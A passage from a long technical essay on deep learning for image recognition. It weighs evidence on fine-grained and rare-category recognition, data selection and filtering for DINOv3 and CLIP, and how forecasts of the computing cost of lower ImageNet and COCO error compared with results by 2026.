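Some evidence that networks generalise across factors already existed in 2018. Yuille and Liu themselves cite experiments in which networks trained on many categories learned a new one from a few examples. They suggest that such a network, like a child who already knows many objects, has enough building blocks to assemble a new object. The effect is now large. The best network in the study by Zhai and colleagues reached almost 85% accuracy on ImageNet with ten labelled photographs per category. Ten photographs can't show a category from every side and in every light, so the pretrained features must already account for much of that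 variation. However, the network had probably seen many of the same kinds of object in pretraining.

ObjectNet tests the point more directly because its images deliberately vary viewpoint and background. The networks of 2019 scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. DINOv3 scores about 9 points lower, although its linear probe learned the categories only from ImageNet's more ordinary views. If networks needed separate examples of every combination, even a thousandfold larger training set would have made little difference, since it would still contain a negligible share of the combinations. Some of the gain could still come from coverage, because nobody knows how many overturned chairs appear in a billion web images. A strict test would have to keep chosen pairings of object and viewpoint out of the training set.

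Networks do much worse when they have to tell one individual from another. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 open multimodal models could tell if two wildlife photographs showed the same animal. In the hardest pairs, photographs of different animals had similar poses, lighting and backgrounds, while photographs of the same animal looked as different as possible. Only the markings, such as a zebra's stripes, gave the right answer. Seventeen of the 18 models did worse than chance on these pairs, which means they tended to mistake similar photographs for photographs of the same animal. MegaDescriptor, a network built for this task, failed in the same way on zebras. On random pairs, the models averaged 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, and MegaDescriptor reached 68.3% on zebras.

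The researchers chose the hard pairs using DINOv2's features, so the test targets a weakness that many encoders may share. They report no human score, and some pairs may be close to impossible. But the results on random pairs are poor too. The reply to Yuille and Liu is fairly convincing for recognizing kinds of object, but weak for telling apart individuals that differ only in small markings.

### Rare and fine-grained categories in 2026

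Fine-grained recognition means telling apart close relatives, such as two albatross species or two versions of an airliner, where the differences are small and the names are rare. Multimodal models now have to do this without a list of categories to choose from. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,500 questions that ask for the exact name of something in a picture. For a photograph of a Bichon Frise, "dog" counts as wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, and Kimi K2.5, from the company that made the test, scored 46.3%. Harder questions tended to be about things whose names are rarer in web text, which is consistent with the concept-frequency study.

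Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that all five of their trial models answered correctly and thinned out the other easy ones, so the 47% does not mean that the model can name about half of the world's objects. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a higher score on the same test, 58.1%, from May 2026. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), another test of visual knowledge in which models can't look anything up, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 57.1%. Larger versions of both Gemini and the open model Qwen3.5 did better on it than smaller ones. These results probably understate what is now possible because they don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

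The fall in accuracy as questions become more specific is clearest in biology. Rayeed and colleagues tested their 18 models, which had between 4 and 38 billion parameters, on classifying 100,000 photographs of organisms at several levels of specificity. The table compares them with BioCLIP-2, a CLIP-type encoder specialised for organisms.

| Level | Average of 18 models | Best of 18 | BioCLIP-2 |
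|---|---|---|---|
| Class (such as birds) | 54.5% | 73.1% | 87.4% |
| Family | 38.2% | 61.2% | 77.5% |
| Scientific name of the species | 12.3% | 26.9% | 54.4% |

BioCLIP-2 has the advantages of choosing from a fixed list of names and being tested on photographs from the same collection it trained on. But it is also a deep network, as are the specialised models that beat general ones elsewhere. On a standard test of aircraft types, Yu and colleagues report 95.4% for the best specialised model, against 78.9% for a linear probe on features from a multimodal model. General models evidently fall short of what deep learning can already do with suitable data and training.

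Rayeed and colleagues conclude that larger models help mostly with coarse categories. When InternVL3 grew from 8 to 38 billion parameters, its score rose by 18.7 points for class and 6.5 points for scientific names. But the proportional gain was larger for scientific names, at about half, than for class, at just over a third. Enlarging the image encoder alone seems to help less. In tests by Yu and colleagues, moving to a larger DINOv2 model raised average fine-grained accuracy by 0.6 points, and moving to a still larger one added 0.3 points.

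### Comparing features with answers

A multimodal model can fail to name an object because its image features lack the necessary detail, or because the model doesn't connect those features with the right word. More images might repair the first fault, while the second calls for examples that link images to names. Yu and colleagues separated the two by training a linear probe on the features and comparing it with the model's answers in conversation. These are their results for Qwen3-VL, in percent:

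| Images | Linear probe | Multiple-choice answers | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | 96.0 | 71.3 | 62.9 |
| Skin conditions | 72.5 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| Aircraft types | 55.7 | 92.3 | 81.4 |
| Dog breeds | 77.3 | 96.3 | 92.5 |

On remote-sensing images, the probe was far more accurate than the model's answers, even though it chose among all the categories and the model chose from a short list. The features must therefore contain enough detail, and the model fails to link them to words. The probe was given labelled examples of these categories, which the model may have lacked. That possible lack supports the same diagnosis, because further training on such specialised images greatly improved the model's answers. The probe was also more accurate on skin images, by 6 points for Qwen3-VL and 39 for LLaVA.

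For aircraft and dogs, the answers scored higher than the probe. Yu and colleagues infer that the visual features are the weak point in these cases, but the comparison can't establish this. The probe had to choose among all aircraft types, which is harder than choosing from a short list, so its lower score may only reflect the harder task.

Some detail also disappears when LLaVA translates the encoder's image features into a form that its language model can process. Linear probes lost an average of 3.4 points after this translation, and 6.6 points on birds. When Yu and colleagues retrained the translating layer with texts that named the exact category, the loss on birds shrank to 4.7 points. Ordinary captions probably contribute to the loss, because they often use the word "bird" instead of naming the species.

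Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. The 18 models that Rayeed and colleagues tested gave the correct common name for 3.9% of the organisms without answer options and for 64.5% when choosing from four names. The researchers take this as proof that the models contain the knowledge but can't retrieve it. However, the wrong options were random members of the same class, so a model that recognises an owl can often rule out a duck, a finch and a gull without identifying the owl's species. In a stricter test by Yu and colleagues, where the wrong options were birds of the same genus, InternVL3 got 61.2% right, compared with 99.8% at the class level. The 3.9% is probably too low, because the 18 models did better with scientific names than with common names, which often have several versions.

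*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models know more than they recall. The researchers tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about a person, place or object in a picture. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the subject. When the researchers added the subject's name to the question, the models answered 84.9% of those cases correctly.

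For pictures that a model identified in some attempts but not in others, Min and colleagues then inserted a sentence into a failed chain of reasoning. A sentence naming a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. In these cases the model had already learned the name and needed the right cue to retrieve it. Training two models to look for such details raised average accuracy by about 2 points on three recognition tests, so better retrieval recovers only a small part of what they miss.

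### Looking the answer up

A model with access to the web or a picture library can look up what it doesn't recognise, as people do, so it might not need to memorise every rare object. Li and Peng (2026), in *FIKA-BENCH*, tested this on 311 pictures of objects whose exact identity people had confirmed from outside sources. They kept only cases that were hard for strong models working from memory. Of 9,110 photographs from six older data sets, 97 passed this and other checks. Scores should therefore be low, and the important result is how much lookup improves them.

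Search tools added little. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored 18.3% from memory and 19.0% with search tools, a difference of two pictures. Kimi K2.6 got the best score, 25.1%, working from memory. Much of the trouble was that models used the tools badly. When a small Qwen model ran in one of the search systems, 90% of its tool calls failed, mostly because it requested tools that did not exist, though its score still rose from 9.0% to 13.8%. Across the four systems that Li and Peng examined in detail, just over half of the failures involved finding the wrong object or misjudging the visual evidence.

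Lookup helped more when the picture contained something easy to search for. Many of the 43 aircraft photographs show a registration mark, and public databases list the exact model for each mark. A procedure for finding and checking the mark raised accuracy from 20.9% to 34.9%, or from 9 aircraft to 15. With a readable mark, the system doesn't have to recognise the aircraft's shape. A mushroom has no such mark, so the system must compare it with reference pictures, which takes the same fine visual discrimination as naming it from memory.

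Reference collections also cover rare subjects less well. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that searches Wikipedia and its database Wikidata. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject's page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. In 26% of the 1,200 failures examined, the subject was missing from the collection.

A model must also detect when it needs to search. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in their answers, Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of cases, although it was right less than half the time. A system that searches only when its confidence is low would rarely look up the objects it gets wrong.

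Lookup can still reduce the data needed for each rare object. A shop could add a new shoe to its catalogue with a few pictures, without retraining the network. But the network can match a customer's photograph to those pictures only if it has already learned, from many other shoes, which differences separate two shoe models and which come from the lighting or the angle.

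## Better-chosen data instead of more data

In the ocarina example, 900 deliberately collected photographs were as useful as 3.6 billion random ones. Choosing images well is also the smallest change that can test the critics' fourth premise, that nothing within deep learning fixes the important failures.

### Why most extra examples are redundant

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* whether choosing training examples better could reduce error faster than the usual power law predicts. They reasoned that if ten times as much data lowers the error only from 3% to 2%, most of the new examples must repeat what the network has already learned.

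They analysed the simplest kind of learner, a perceptron, which outputs yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random examples, and another, the student, learns from them. The teacher's weights define a boundary between the yes and no examples. Examples near the boundary are hard, and examples far from it are easy because even a roughly correct student gets them right.

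As the student's boundary approaches the teacher's, the two label examples differently only in a thin wedge. Fewer and fewer random examples fall into that wedge, and the rest add almost nothing. In this model, doubling the number of random examples halves the error, an exponent of *c* = 1.

Which examples to keep depends on how much data is available. A model learns the rough direction of the decision boundary from easy examples and its details from hard ones. When data is scarce, a model trained only on hard examples overfits them and does worse than one trained on a random selection, so it is better to keep the easy examples. When data is plentiful, the model learns the rough direction anyway, so the hard examples are more useful.

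If someone always keeps the hardest tenth of the pool, then as the pool grows, the error first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, then returns to a power law with the same exponent as before. To preserve the exponential fall, they have to keep an ever smaller fraction as the pool grows. Each example kept then still adds about the same amount of new information.

The exponential curve shows how error falls with the number of examples kept. The pool they come from has to grow even faster, so the method mainly saves training time rather than the work of collecting images. It also needs an almost perfect ranking. The ideal curve assumes that the examples are ranked by the teacher's own boundary, which is what the network is being trained to learn. In practice, a partly trained network has to rank them. If its boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, which in this model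 means an error rate of 5.6%, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, or 11% error, that limit rises to 46%. Once the limit is reached, the error follows a power law again.

### What selection achieved on real images

The predictions partly held for deep networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, a convolutional network did better when trained on easy examples if the pool was small and on hard examples if it was large. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number images, selecting more strictly from larger pools made the error fall faster than a power law over the range that Sorscher and colleagues tested.

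The saving on ImageNet was small, though. The group compared ten ways of ranking its training images by difficulty. Most worked poorly, and with the best ones the group could drop about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. With an exponent of 0.3, dropping 20% at random would raise the excess error by only about 7%, so this hardly changes the outlook. ImageNet may be an unfavourable case, because its makers had already removed many uninformative pictures.

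One of the successful rankings needs no labels, which matters for web collections. It groups images by the features of a self-supervised network and treats an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group. Selection also worked better for pretrained networks. A pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on a well-chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 did at least as well as one fine-tuned on all of it.

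Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, point out that most methods that score examples one by one do worse than random selection when they keep 30% or less of the data. This is a serious problem for data selection because beating the power law requires keeping ever smaller fractions. A network trained only on high-scoring examples learns from an unrepresentative sample, however large the original pool is. Ayed and Hayou suggest correcting for this by adding some random examples, such as 10% of the selected set, but they don't claim that this reliably beats random selection.

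Wrong labels further limit when selecting data helps. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extended the perceptron theory to imperfect labels. In simulations of small and large pools with accurate or inaccurate labels, keeping all the data was best in three of the four cases. A small set of hard examples was better only when the pool was large and the labels were accurate. In a test on ImageNet, a network both labelled the images and selected among them. Easy examples worked better when that network had been trained on 160,000 images, and hard ones when it had been trained on 1.2 million. A likely reason is that mislabelled images also look hard, so selecting hard images also selects errors.

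### How the benefit of filtering wears off

Researchers usually filter captioned web images for quality rather than difficulty. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP networks on either a full set of 128 million image-text pairs or the 10% whose captions best matched their images, as scored by an existing CLIP network.

After 128 million images, counting repeats, training on the filtered set gave scores 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks. This was ten passes through the filtered set and one through the unfiltered set. Beyond about 450 million images, or about 35 passes through the filtered set, the unfiltered set gave better results. Less strict filters followed the same pattern. In a short run, keeping the best 10 to 20% of images gave the highest scores and keeping 40% gave the lowest. The longest run reversed this order.

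Goyal and colleagues describe this with a scaling exponent that shrinks as images repeat:

cₖ = c · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here *k* is the number of times the network has already seen an image, and *τ* is the number of repeats after which the exponent halves. A good image starts with a higher *c* but loses value with repetition, until a new image of lower quality helps more. The best filter therefore depends on how long the network trains. This point may come later with larger pools, because the number of image-caption comparisons that CLIP can learn from grows with the square of the pool's size.

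### Repeating a small set of satellite images

*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (October 2026) found a case in which heavy repetition did no harm. Researchers in Armenia trained networks on random subsets of seven image collections using iBOT, an image-only method related to DINOv2. They tested the features mainly with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the labelled images with the most similar features. The table shows how subsets compared with the full pool after training on the same number of images, counting repeats.

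| Collection | Full pool | Subset | Images seen | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 51.2 million | 1.5% | 200 million | +3.11 |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 11.0 million | 6.25% | 300 million | +1.13 |
| Ego4D (head-mounted cameras) | 38.4 million | 6.25% | 400 million | +1.10 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 50% | 20 million | +0.93 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 50% | 100 million | −4.65 |

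Pool size made little difference on the two collections of driving scenes. In the Maxar run, each of the subset's 750,000 images appeared about 267 times, compared with four times for images in the full pool.

The collections differ in how much their images overlap. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly in different seasons and weather, so a small sample covers most of what the pool contains. ImageNet has far fewer images, chosen to show many kinds of object, and removing half of them removes variety needed for the recognition tests. The network can't use that variety in a short training run, which may be why the half-size set was slightly ahead at 20 million images seen.

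Overlap explains why leaving out 98.5% of Maxar did no harm, but not why it helped. The researchers suggest that small subsets may omit some unhelpful images, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a random subset contains about the same share of them as the full pool. The subset's advantage on Maxar shrank from 3.11 points with nearest neighbours to 0.76 with a trained linear classifier. Apparently both networks contained most of the useful information, but training on the full pool made it harder to use with nearest neighbours.

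On Maxar, careful selection had no advantage over random selection. *Beyond Data Size*, an earlier short paper by Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, argued that a subset's diversity can matter as much as its size. In the later study, random subsets, two kinds chosen for variety and one chosen for picture quality scored within 0.3 points of each other after 50 million images seen. After 100 million, the two kinds chosen for variety had fallen slightly below the full pool, while the random and quality-based subsets were still ahead of it.

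The researchers also fitted a formula that allows a smaller pool to win:

accuracy = L − A/C^α − D · [log(1 + U)]^β · [log(1 + R)]^γ

*C* is the number of images seen, *U* the number of unique images among them and *R* the average number of times each appeared. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted longer runs more accurately than competing formulas on Maxar, SATLAS and Ego4D, but it does not hold in general. On ImageNet its predictions were off by 9.5 points on average, compared with 5.1 for a formula that ignores pool size.

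Most of these networks had only about 86 million parameters, and the researchers ran each experiment once. On Maxar, the subset's advantage was larger for a network with 300 million parameters than for a small one, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain it. But DINOv3 is more than twenty times larger than the 300-million-parameter network, and these experiments don't show how a network of that size would behave.

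### How Meta selected the images for DINOv3

The largest test of data selection for image-only training is DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2's features to sort these into 200 million small groups of similar images, then merged the groups into 8 million, 800,000, 100,000 and finally 25,000. They then sampled evenly across the groups so that subjects with millions of nearly identical photographs did not crowd out rarer ones. This left 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool.

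The training data also contained several public data sets, including ImageNet, and images from the pool that resembled those in chosen benchmark data sets. One in ten training batches contained only ImageNet images.

To measure the effect of the data, they trained a network on each of the four versions of the dataset in a shorter run. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet, ObjectNet and iNaturalist 2021, which tests recognition of plant and animal species. The last column gives the precision for finding pictures of the same Paris landmark.

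| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced groups only | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to benchmarks only | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The row for balanced groups is the fairest test of selection, because that method didn't search for images like those in the benchmarks. Balancing removed more than a third of the errors on species but only about 7% of those on ObjectNet. This makes sense, since balancing should help most where errors come from subjects being rare. However, the groups reflect what DINOv2 can distinguish, so a rare mushroom that DINOv2 confuses with a common one gets no extra weight.

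The short run also favoured selection. If it used the same batch size as the main run, each network saw about 820 million images, fewer than the balanced set contains, so there would have been almost none of the repetition that reduced the advantage of filtering in the CLIP experiments.

### DINOv3 against Web-DINO

Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 but much less carefully selected data. On iNaturalist 2018, another species test, DINOv3 scored 85.6% and Web-DINO 65.3%. The older DINOv2 also beat Web-DINO, scoring 80.7% with 1.1 billion parameters and 142 million selected images, so a bigger network and more images don't guarantee better recognition of species. On Places205, a test of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, DINOv3 and Web-DINO scored almost the same, at 70.0% and 69.6%.

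Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on images from MetaCLIP, a collection already filtered for training CLIP, so it is not quite accurate for Siméoni and colleagues to describe Web-DINO as trained without data curation. The two encoders also differ in several other ways.

| | DINOv3 | Web-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of images | Instagram and public data sets | Web images from MetaCLIP |
| Benchmark data | ImageNet and similar images added | None added |
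| Images seen | About 4.1 billion in the main stage | Up to 8 billion |
| Layers | 40 | 32 |
| Image width in pixels | 256, later 512 and 768 | 224, in some versions later 378 or 518 |
| Training recipe | Revised for the larger network | DINOv2's, unchanged |
| Extra stage to preserve local detail | Yes | No |

The short runs give a rough estimate of how much the data contributed to DINOv3's lead over Web-DINO. On iNaturalist 2021, DINOv3 leads by 15.7 points, and replacing the unselected pool with the final mixture raised the score by 16.9 points. On ObjectNet, DINOv3 leads by 9.3 points, but the same change added only 2.5 points. The choice of images could therefore explain the whole gap on iNaturalist and about a quarter of the gap on ObjectNet. The estimate is rough because unselected Instagram pictures are not the same as Web-DINO's training set, and because some of the benefit comes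 from images that resemble the tests.

Most of DINOv3's 12.6-point improvement over DINOv2 on ObjectNet probably came from the larger network and the changes in training. Even the short run on unselected images reached 70.3%, compared with DINOv2's 66.4%.

### What filtering removes

Filtering the training data can improve some abilities at the expense of others. Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO encoders with 2 billion parameters only on images containing charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. With the same number of images seen, the score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, while the score on general questions fell from 72.8 to 70.7. A CLIP encoder trained on the full collection with captions scored 36.1 on the text and chart questions. A milder filter, which kept the half of the images with any visible text, raised the text and chart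 score to 33.2 without lowering the general score.

Quality filters can also remove images from places already under-represented on the web. In the 100-billion-image study, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP network to select 5 billion pairs of images and English captions. They found that such filters, normally used to raise benchmark scores, disproportionately exclude images from some cultures, and that the resulting bias was still significant at the largest scale. A probable cause is that a CLIP network gives low scores to pairs unlike its training data, so the filter removes unfamiliar scenes along with bad captions.

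Selection can also increase the share of rare languages. The group raised seven languages, which each made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data, to 1% each. Results improved on tests in those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, with little loss in the common languages. The harm therefore comes from the criterion used to select the data. Sorscher and colleagues had a similar problem on ImageNet. With every difficulty ranking they used, selection made the categories more unequal in size, and they had to rebalance them to prevent a loss of accuracy.

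### Synthetic images and labels

Image generators could in principle supply the rare objects that a collection lacks. Dohmatob and colleagues cite earlier work in which generated data helped, for example when the generator was much stronger than the model being trained, or when researchers guided it with outside information. They also cite findings that adding synthetic data brings smaller gains than adding data made by people, and that models can degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output.

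Their own experiment on this danger used real photographs with machine-made labels. A network labelled ImageNet's images, a new network trained on those labels, and the cycle repeated. Accuracy fell from round to round when training used all the images, but remained stable when it used only hard examples with valid labels. This supports checking machine-made labels, but it provides little evidence about generated pictures.

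Rare objects are harder, however, because generators learn from the same web images as the encoders. Udandarao and colleagues found that both do worse on rare concepts, so a generator is likely to draw a wormsnake badly.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

In the scaling law, error = a · x⁻ᶜ + e, better data could lower the starting point *a*, raise the exponent *c* or lower the limit *e*. Sorscher's theory predicts that selecting a fixed fraction of the data changes only *a* in the long run. Raising *c* requires increasingly strict selection and an almost perfect ranking of the examples, and the signs that this works come from small data sets. The experiments with DINOv3's data used a single training length, so they can't show which parameter changed. In the CLIP experiments, the filtered set started with a lower error but levelled off sooner. The evidence so far mostly suggests that better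 data lowers *a*.

Such a shift can still replace a lot of data. Halving the excess error with random images alone takes about ten times as many images if *c* = 0.3, and about a thousand times as many if *c* = 0.1. The flatter the curve, the more random images a good selection replaces, provided the selected images don't run out.

This weakens the fourth premise for rare and similar-looking categories. Meta cut errors in identifying species by more than a third by selecting better from images it already had, without changing the network or its objective. But selection can't supply images missing from the pool, and it did little for the unusual views in ObjectNet. If deep learning is to fix those failures, most of the improvement has to come from larger networks or different training.

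## What further gains cost, and how forecasts fared

The critics' third premise also has an economic version, that deep networks could keep improving but nobody could afford the improvements. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued this in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, using 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection and three language tasks. They compared error rates with the computing power used to achieve them, where the papers gave enough detail, and extended the trend.

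### Why costs should grow with the fourth power

The argument starts from the statistical result that when a model estimates something from *n* examples, its typical error shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√*n*. Making the error *k* times smaller therefore takes at least *k*² times as many examples.

The size of the network adds to the cost, because deep networks often have more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the leading classifier when Thompson and colleagues wrote, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million labelled images. If the network has to grow in step with the data, it also needs *k*² times as many parameters. The cost of training is proportional to the product of the two:

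computing power ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

So a tenfold improvement takes at least 100 times as many images, a network 100 times as large and 10,000 times as much computing power.

A simulation by Thompson and colleagues shows why a flexible model can be worth the extra data and computing power it needs. Only 10 of 1,000 variables affected the answer. A model with just those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy. A model with all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to reach the same accuracy, or 175 with a penalty on unnecessary variables. But a model with nine of the right variables and one wrong one soon stopped improving, and the penalized 1,000-variable model overtook it. Using expert knowledge to choose variables saves data and computing power, but it limits accuracy if the experts miss a relevant variable.

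The fourth power is only a rough guide for image recognition. The statistical result applies to errors in estimating a number, not to the share of images a network gets wrong. Large encoders also no longer need more parameters than images. The largest network in Google's 100-billion-image study had about 600 million parameters, fewer than one per hundred images. For a network of fixed size, the same reasoning gives *k*² instead of *k*⁴, although the network eventually runs out of capacity.

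### The growth they measured

Among published ImageNet classifiers, computing power had grown with about the ninth power of the factor by which error fell (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9), which corresponds to an exponent *c* of 0.11 in the usual scaling law. At that rate, halving the error takes about 500 (2⁹) times as much computing power. A later article, *Deep Learning’s Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of NASNet-A, a 2018 network that had half of AlexNet's error and used more than 1,000 times as much computing power. Better hardware supplied only a sixfold increase, and the rest came from using more processors or running them longer.

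The ninth power is based on the number of operations a network uses to process one image. When Thompson and colleagues instead measured the hardware and time used for training, the exponent rose to about 14 for ImageNet and about 50 for object detection.

These exponents come from comparing networks that different groups built with different methods, so they are less reliable than a scaling law from a controlled experiment. Computing power explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet error. The fit also has no term for irreducible error, the part that more computing power can't remove. If 5 percentage points of the error were irreducible, the progress from AlexNet to the best network of 2020 would imply an exponent of about 6.6 instead of 9 for the remaining error, and no amount of computing power would bring the total error down to 5%.

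### The forecast for 2025

Thompson and colleagues extended their curves to lower error rates. The table shows two of their projections and the lowest errors published by late 2026. For COCO, the error is 100 minus the average precision.

| Test | Error in 2020 | Target | Operations needed, in billions | Projected cost | Lowest error by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | 10¹⁹ | $100 billion | 6.4% |
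| COCO | 46.7% | 30% | 10²³ | $10¹⁵ | 33.9% |

In their 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues projected that if recent gains continued, the best ImageNet error would be 5% by 2025, and training that network would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They did not expect anyone to pay for this, and concluded that researchers would either find more efficient methods or stop making progress.

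The projected cost is very uncertain. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and the projected 100,000-fold increase in computing power is roughly the 14th power of that. With the ninth power, the same improvement takes about 1,800 times as much computing power and costs about $2 billion. An exponential curve, which fitted the data about as well, gave 10²⁷ billion operations. Thompson and colleagues also published that figure, but the 2021 article used only the lower one.

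### What happened on ImageNet

Nobody seems to have reached 5% error under the usual test conditions. The lowest published error is 6.4%, from *OmniVec2* (2025), which describes a network trained on data including images, video, audio and text. Its predecessor, *OmniVec* (2023), had an error of 7.6%. However, CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) still ranked CoCa first in May, with 9.0%, so the 6.4% figure warrants some caution.

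*StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) reaches about 96% accuracy, but under easier conditions than the standard test, where a program must classify each image without using the others. Its program processes images sorted by category, 16 at a time, so on average 92% of a batch belongs to the same category, and it combines information across the batch. This makes sense for video frames or a burst of photographs of one object.

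Wrong labels make it hard to draw conclusions from the missed date. According to the 2026 relabelling, 6,036 of the 50,000 validation images have a wrong label. A network with 5% error disagrees with only 2,500 labels, so it must reproduce at least 3,536 of the wrong ones, or 59%. Using more computing power to recognise objects cannot by itself achieve that.

Thompson and colleagues were therefore right that computing power alone would not bring the error down to 5% by 2025, but perhaps partly for the wrong reason. Their cost estimate for 5% remains untested. Their curve implies that reaching the 6.4% error of *OmniVec2* would take about 3,000 times the computing power of 2020 and cost roughly $3 billion, far more than anyone is known to have spent on an image classifier.

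### The projection for detection failed

COCO allows a better test of the cost curve because the best detectors came fairly close to the target. Siméoni and colleagues report an average precision of 66.1 for the detector built on DINOv3, an error of 33.9%. Interpolating between the 2020 error and the target implies that this result should have taken about 3 × 10²⁰ billion operations and cost about $3 trillion.

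DINOv3's main training run took 61,440 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use a simple formula to convert such figures into operations:

operations = seconds × processors × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Training DINOv3 took about 7 × 10¹³ billion operations, given a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and their usual assumption that 30% of the peak is achieved. An estimate from the size of the network and the number of training steps is two or three times that. By either estimate, training the encoder took about as much computing power as Thompson and colleagues give for the best detector of 2020. The projection was too high by a factor of more than a million.

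Developing a network also takes computing power for failed attempts and smaller experiments. Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole project took 9 million processor hours, almost 150 times as many as the final run, and emitted about 2,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At an assumed $3 per processor hour, the final run cost less than $200,000 and the whole project about $27 million. Even the whole project used less than a ten-thousandth of the projected computing power.

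On ImageNet, however, DINOv3's linear probe has an error of 11.6%, slightly above the best result of 2020, for about the same computing power. Mishra and colleagues present the 10.7% error of their 2026 encoder as a record for a linear probe. Retraining the whole network might lower these errors, but by this test alone, efficiency has improved little in five years.

### Better algorithms lower the price of a fixed result

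The main reply to the cost argument is that reaching a given accuracy gets cheaper every year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. If hardware followed Moore's law, the long-standing trend in chip performance, it became about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains would have made training to that accuracy almost 500 times cheaper.

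AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to the results of 124 ImageNet models:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

*S* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, *C* is effective computing power, and *D* is effective data. *C* and *D* each rise with the logarithm of the actual amount and with the year of publication, which captures how much better later models use the same resources. By the fitted values, a year of progress had about the same effect as using 2.8 times as much computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to resampled data to account for uncertainty, and they estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

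They also divided the gains among algorithms, computing power and data. They started with the values for an old model, replaced them one at a time with those of a newer one, and recorded how much each change raised the predicted accuracy. Because the results depend on the order of the changes, they averaged them over all possible orders. These averages are known as Shapley values. ViT-e and ViT-H/14 in the table are large Google transformers.

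| From | To | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Algorithms mattered most in the early years, while later gains depended more on scale. Nearly all the algorithmic progress reduced the computing power needed. The estimated reduction in the data needed was smaller and could have been zero, so this progress may not help much with rare objects, for which there are too few images.

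The estimate has other weaknesses. Most papers did not report their total computing power, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to calculate it from the network's design and the length of training. The formula also assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate, and 124 models are too few to check this. No newer estimate for vision seems to exist, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still cites this one.

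Thompson and colleagues had found much the same rate. When they added a time trend to their own fit, three years of better algorithms were worth as much as ten times more computing power, so the computing power needed for a given result halved every 11 months. But they interpreted this differently. They suspected that better algorithms mainly make it possible to match existing results with less computing power, and that improving on the best result might still need more computing power.

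If the nine-month halving rate also applied to new results, the $100 billion network of 2020 would cost about $400 million in 2026, not counting better hardware. It would cost about $14 billion if the halving took 25 months, and less than $500,000 if it took four. This range is too wide to show whether a particular improvement is affordable. But the COCO result shows that a projection based on one period's methods can be badly wrong within five years.

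The economic argument therefore supports the third premise only for a fixed set of methods. It gives little support to the fourth premise, that no change within deep learning is enough, because the methods that lowered the cost were forms of deep learning. Thompson and colleagues wanted much more efficient methods but left open whether those would be new forms of deep learning or something else.

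### Small networks that learn from a large one

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student takes less computation to run, and the teacher's outputs give it more to learn from than images alone.

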